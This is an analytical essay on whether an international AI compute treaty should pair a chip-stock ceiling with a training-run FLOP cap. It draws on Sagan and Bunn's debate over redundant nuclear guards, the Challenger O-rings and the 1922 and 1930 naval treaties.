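The simplest argument for layering, that a violator has to beat both limits, holds only if the chips themselves enforce the run cap. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP and lets each country hold one million H100-equivalents. A government would need about 80,000 chips to complete a banned run within a year. Without that enforcement, it could take them from declared sites and deceive the inspectors, or buy them secretly and keep them out of the chip count, but it wouldn't need to do both.

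A better argument for combining the two limits is that each restricts things the other allows. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a million H100s could complete twelve runs of 10^27 FLOP in a year, and the run cap would allow all twelve, along with unlimited inference. The hardware ceiling restricts both the number of runs and the amount of inference. But the ceiling alone would let a developer use all million chips for one run and reach 10^28 FLOP in ten months, which the run cap would forbid.

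A ceiling also gives inspectors more time to correct a failed run check. If they overlook a banned run that uses a country's whole stock of chips, they have four weeks to notice under a ceiling of one million chips and nearly five months under a ceiling of 200,000. This is probably the strongest argument for the second limit, because the delay doesn't depend on anyone understanding what the chips are doing. However, the ceiling has to be low relative to the cap for the delay to be useful.

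### What the second limit costs

A stock ceiling needs agreed definitions of an AI chip and an H100-equivalent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has to define a cluster, a training run, post-training and a FLOP. Governments can dispute each definition, and developers can try to work around it.

More checks can also mean more false alarms. Suppose two checks each catch 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 3 per cent of permitted jobs, and that their errors are unrelated. If inspectors investigate whenever either check flags a job, they catch 96 per cent of violations but also investigate about 6 per cent of permitted jobs. If they investigate only when both checks flag a job, they investigate about 0.1 per cent of permitted jobs but catch only 64 per cent of violations.

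| Rule for investigating | Violations caught | False alarms per 10,000 permitted jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One check only | 80% | 300 |
| Two checks, either raises an alarm | 96% | About 590 |
| Two checks, both raise an alarm | 64% | 9 |

Under the last rule, inspectors with two checks catch fewer violations than inspectors with one. That rule might suit a domestic regulator that supervises many honest companies. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophic model would need the middle rule, and enough staff to handle nearly twice as many false alarms.

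A second layer also increases the risk of leaking sensitive information, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their agreement. Counting chips reveals where a country keeps its computing power, and approving training runs reveals training code and data.

Finally, a second layer can create false confidence. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) discusses measures that look protective but add little real security. Such measures can still be useful because governments can agree on them quickly while negotiating better ones, and because they get inspectors inside facilities, where informal conversations may be valuable. They become a problem when officials mistake them for real security or come to prefer them. A run cap that relies on developers' own reports could be a useful first step in a treaty, but it would be dangerous if governments accepted a higher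 hardware ceiling because of it.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: an extra safeguard can cause a failure that disables all the others, people may do less when they expect others to do the job, and organisations may take greater risks when they feel protected.

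Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his illustration of the first problem, which concerns aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine failed on a tenth of flights, which is absurdly often but keeps the arithmetic simple, the chance of losing a plane with n engines would be:

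risk = 1 − (1 − 0.04)^n + 0.06^n

The first part of the formula, 1 − (1 − 0.04)^n, is the chance that at least one engine fails destructively. The last term is the chance that all of them simply stop. The risk is 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two, 11.5 per cent with three and 15.1 per cent with four. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

A run-approval system could do similar damage to a hardware ceiling. Inspectors would read developers' code, and if one of them leaked an efficient training method, violators everywhere would need fewer chips and the existing ceiling would be too high. A dispute over refused runs could also drive a country out of the treaty, which would end the chip counts.

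A second layer can still be worthwhile if it is unlikely enough to make the agreement collapse. In the previous section's example, one check missed 20 per cent of violations, and two checks with some shared weaknesses missed 8 per cent. If every violation succeeded once the agreement collapsed, the second check would be worth adding unless it raised the chance of collapse by more than about 13 percentage points. A chip count probably wouldn't raise it by nearly that much, but giving the United States and China a veto over each other's training runs might.

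### When people rely on each other

Sagan's second concern, which he called social shirking, applies to organisations more than machines. Adding a second engine to a plane doesn't make the first run worse, but a guard who knows that colleagues are also watching may pay less attention.

Matthew Bunn of Harvard replied to Sagan in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), which showed how much Sagan's result depended on one assumption. Sagan's model started with a guard who was 75 per cent effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The table gives the chance of stopping an attack if any one guard is enough.

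| Number of guards | Sagan's subtraction | Bunn's multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Two guards are better than one in both versions, so shirking is a weak objection to a second layer of compute rules. It could be a strong objection to the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose. Bunn found Sagan's version less plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, but he stressed that nobody had public data on how strong the effect is.

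In compute rules, shirking seems most likely where two organisations have overlapping duties. A cloud company might stop checking a customer's records closely because the regulator has approved the run, while the regulator assumes that the cloud company would have noticed extra chips. One remedy is to make each organisation responsible for checking a separate fact, such as the number of chips in the building. Bunn also recommends mock attacks, but notes that guards know when they are being tested. Inspectors who expected a test would be alert too, so tests would tend to understate shirking.

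Bunn also cited interviews suggesting that some American nuclear plants had responded to the demand for more security by overworking their guards, weakening background checks and holding down pay. A compute treaty could easily lead to the same problems, because it would need many inspectors quickly and few people understand AI hardware. But Bunn noted that a larger force can post guards in pairs, so that no single traitor controls a critical task. The draft treaty's requirement for both an American and a Chinese signature has the same advantage.

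Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tests Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation where managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and the managers' ability to supervise guards stays fixed. Security rises for a while, then falls before it reaches the target, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards. Shirking alone wastes effort but doesn't make security worse. The simulation can't show how often this happens in reality, since the decline follows from the assumption that supervision never improves. But it suggests that a treaty organisation should build up its vetting before it recruits hundreds of inspectors.

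### When a safeguard invites more risk

Sagan's third concern, which he called overcompensation, fits compute rules best. One of his examples was the safety cap on aspirin bottles, which led some parents to leave the bottles within reach of children.

His main example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might stiffen the first seal. Managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold also affected. Others emphasise pressure to launch, or a gradual acceptance of risk at NASA, so the backup seal may have been only one reason for the decision.

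The layered designs accept a similar trade on purpose. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 H100s can stay open because inspectors will check what it does. If the monitoring failed, the site could exceed the draft's run cap of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. There would be no low hardware ceiling to back up the run cap, because the draft allows so many chips on the promise of good run checks.

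This trade may still be reasonable, since it lets people continue to use AI. But if a government allows a larger stock of hardware because it also checks training runs, it has used the second layer for convenience and can't also count it as extra safety. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation partly supports this reading. In it, overcompensation didn't reduce security by itself, but it meant that one common error could do much more harm.

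Bunn regarded Sagan's article as a warning and noted that it didn't recommend against more guards. For compute rules, the warning is most useful before negotiators settle on a ceiling. They could ask how many chips they would allow if there were no checks on training runs, and treat any chips above that number as a risk they have chosen to take.

### Battleships and cruisers

The closest historical parallel to a layered compute treaty is a pair of naval agreements between the world wars. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. It set both a total tonnage for each country's battleships and a maximum tonnage for each ship (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). Britain and the United States could each replace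 their fleets with up to 525,000 tons of battleships, enough for 15 ships of the maximum size. The treaty limited aircraft carriers in the same way.

The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller warship that navies used to patrol trade routes, to 10,000 tons, but it didn't limit the total tonnage of cruisers because the governments couldn't agree on a figure. The second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on the total. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces its text.

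| Type of ship | Limit per ship | Total in 1922 (US / Britain / Japan) | Change in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 tons | No replacements begun before 1937, with exceptions for France and Italy |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 tons | Totals unchanged |
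| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | None | 323,500 / 339,000 / 208,850 tons |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons from 1930, with three larger boats allowed | None | 52,700 tons each |

The double limit on battleships worked well for more than a decade. According to the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of battleships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The blog adds that the competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty had not limited.

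*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall 1982) describes the heavy cruiser as a product of the treaty itself. Naval architects wanted the most powerful ship that would escape the battleship rules, so they went straight to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a total. By 1929 Britain and the United States were about to begin a cruiser race that would have taken both fleets well above the limits they accepted a year later.

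The totals set in 1930 helped. For four years, the British and American fleets of cruisers and smaller ships stayed close to their earlier size, well below the maximum. Hall calls the treaty partly successful. That qualification is fair because both governments were also short of money and expected deeper cuts at the next conference.

The limits again shaped what navies built. The 1930 treaty divided cruisers by gun size, with a separate total for those with guns above 6.1 inches. According to the engineering institution IET, the American, British and Japanese navies responded with "light" cruisers that had smaller guns but were about as large and powerful as the heavy ones.

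### The ships that weighed too much

Governments reported the weight of their own ships, and the treaties provided no inspectors to check the figures. The measure was also artificial. Ships built to cross the Pacific carried more fuel than ships built for the Mediterranean, so negotiators invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, no ship was ever in this condition.

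Japan declared its Nachi and Atago cruisers at 10,000 tons each, but Hall reports that each weighed about 3,000 tons more. The eight ships in these classes counted for 80,000 tons of Japan's 108,400-ton allowance for heavy cruisers but weighed about 104,000. Because the total was a sum of declared weights, the same false figure hid breaches of both the per-ship limit and the total allowance. Naval Gazing considers a later Japanese class, the Mogami, probably the worst offender.

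The 1930 treaty also limited the number of heavy cruisers, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. That limit was much easier to check, because a foreign naval attaché could count cruisers in a harbour but couldn't weigh them.

Open departure did far more damage to the naval treaty system than cheating on weight, which didn't destroy it. Naval Gazing (2019) argues that critics are wrong to call the treaties ineffective because of the cheating. Japan refused to renew the limits when they ran out at the end of 1936, and Hall found that its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships due for completion in 1937. France and Italy had never accepted the totals of 1930. An escalator clause let Britain, the United States and Japan build more if an outsider's construction threatened them, but Hall writes that they didn't invoke it over French and Italian building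 because they feared upsetting the balance among themselves. He concludes that the system was vulnerable because it left out some countries and some types of weapon.

### What carries over to chips

Naval competition moved to whatever the treaties left unrestricted, and AI developers could shift their efforts in a similar way. A cap on pre-training would encourage reinforcement learning, and a cap on all training would encourage more inference. The naval powers took eight years and a failed conference to add limits on total cruiser tonnage. AI negotiators would have less time, so it makes sense to limit total hardware from the start, even if the first ceiling is generous.

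Understating the speed of chips would be a close equivalent of the false weights. A country's total in H100-equivalents is the number of its chips multiplied by their rated speed, and the size of a training run is often estimated from the same two numbers. If a country understated the speed of its domestic chips by 30 per cent, its hardware total and its training-run estimates would both be 30 per cent too low. Negotiators could copy the 1930 treaty and limit the number of chips as well as their combined speed. That wouldn't reveal a false rating, but it would limit how much a country could gain from one.

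Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Ten cruisers can't combine into a battleship, but ten clusters can train one model if their links are good enough. Warships also took years to build in visible shipyards, and a ship that broke the limits could still be inspected afterwards, whereas a training run may last a few months and leave behind a file.

The naval limits also stayed effective for longer. Hall describes the pace of change in ship design between the wars as extremely slow, so a 35,000-ton limit was about as strict in 1936 as in 1922, whereas a cap on training runs loses most of its force within a few years unless someone lowers it.

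The aims also differ. The naval treaties were meant to preserve a balance between fleets, which a few overweight cruisers changed only a little. Supporters of a strict compute treaty want to prevent even one dangerous model, which makes large breaches much more serious but has less effect on small ones. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run 30 per cent over the cap would gain a violator roughly as much as three months of better training methods.

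### Four designs against the same violations

Bunn suggests judging security against a threat of a stated size, as American nuclear regulators do. The comparison below uses four violations of the imaginary treaty, which caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP and each country's hardware at one million H100-equivalents. All times assume the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed.

- **Secret site:** a government hides 50,000 undeclared chips, which need 19 months to reach the cap.
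- **Misuse of a declared site:** 100,000 chips that supposedly serve customers train a banned model in just under ten months.
- **Divided run:** ten declared sites with 10,000 chips each train one model together. They need at least ten months, though each site alone would need eight years.
- **Open withdrawal:** a country leaves the treaty and uses every chip it has.

The entries in the table are judgements based on how each design works.

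| Violation | Stock ceiling only | Run cap only | Both, with facility checks | Both, with limits built into chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret site | Shows up only as missing chips | Probably only an informant would reveal it | Shows up only as missing chips | New chips block it, older chips don't |
| Misuse of a declared site | Legal | Depends on honest reports | Good chance of detection | Blocked unless the owner defeats the protection |
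| Divided run | Legal | Found if someone combines the records | Good chance if inspectors share records | Blocked only if chips count the run as a whole |
| Open withdrawal | Four weeks to reach the cap | Six days with five million chips | Four weeks | Four weeks, or longer if licences expire or the locks hold |

The secret site is a problem for every design, because 50,000 chips are well within the current margin of error for a national count.

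The main weakness of a hardware ceiling on its own is that it does not forbid misusing a declared site for a training run. Inspectors could watch the run happen and have no grounds to object.

Sharing records is valuable when a developer splits a training run across ten sites, because inspectors who judged each site separately would find all ten harmless. Of the limits built into the hardware, only guarantee processors that add up a run's work across chips would stop a split run.

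The ceiling and the chip licences complement each other most when a country withdraws. Licences that simply switch chips on and off stop a departing country only if they expire before it can finish a training run that exceeds the cap. With a million chips and a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to last less than four weeks. With 200,000 chips they could last nearly five months, so a lower ceiling would let owners renew less often and make an accidental shutdown less likely. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, licences for a million chips would have to expire within 42 minutes, which no data centre could work with.

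### Which additions are worth having

Rival governments that want to cap training runs should also count chips. Apart from informants and intelligence agencies, the chip count is the only part of the system that addresses the risk of secret sites, and inspectors at declared sites need it anyway. Tracking new chips from the factory is probably the next most useful addition, because it makes the count and the checks on training runs more reliable.

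Adding a run cap to a ceiling makes sense if governments want to keep large amounts of computing power available for ordinary use. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, "large" means more than about 80,000 H100-equivalents per holder. If the ceiling is lower than that, a banned run would already take more than a year, and inspectors might do better to look for hidden chips.

Some smaller additions take little extra work. A memory threshold for unregistered clusters, for example, uses the same register and inspectors as a speed threshold. Approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP is much harder to justify, since it would expose the work of many university groups and take inspectors away from larger projects. Limits built into chips could become the most valuable addition, but only after most chips have them. Until then, a government that raised its ceiling because it expected these limits to work would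 repeat the mistake Sagan saw in the Challenger decision.

In several situations, one strict rule would work better than two loose ones. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* argues that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that engineers do better to remove a hazard or simplify the design. For AI, the most direct way to remove the hazard is to have fewer chips. If governments believed that a dangerous model was only months away and didn't trust each other's checks on training runs, they could verify that most large data centres were switched off more easily than they could supervise what those centres did. But a shutdown would also cut off services that hundreds of millions of people use, so it is realistic only as a temporary measure.

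A strict rule can also apply to particular sites. At a data centre that only serves customers, inspectors could forbid all training of large models and limit the links between groups of chips, so they wouldn't have to estimate how many FLOP each run had used. At a military site that refuses detailed inspections, a small fixed allowance of chips would be more credible than a promise about what the chips are doing, if inspectors could count the chips.

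In domestic law, by contrast, a government that only wants safety tests and reports from well-known companies can use a threshold on training runs by itself. Adding a national ceiling on chips would mainly add years of argument with the industry.
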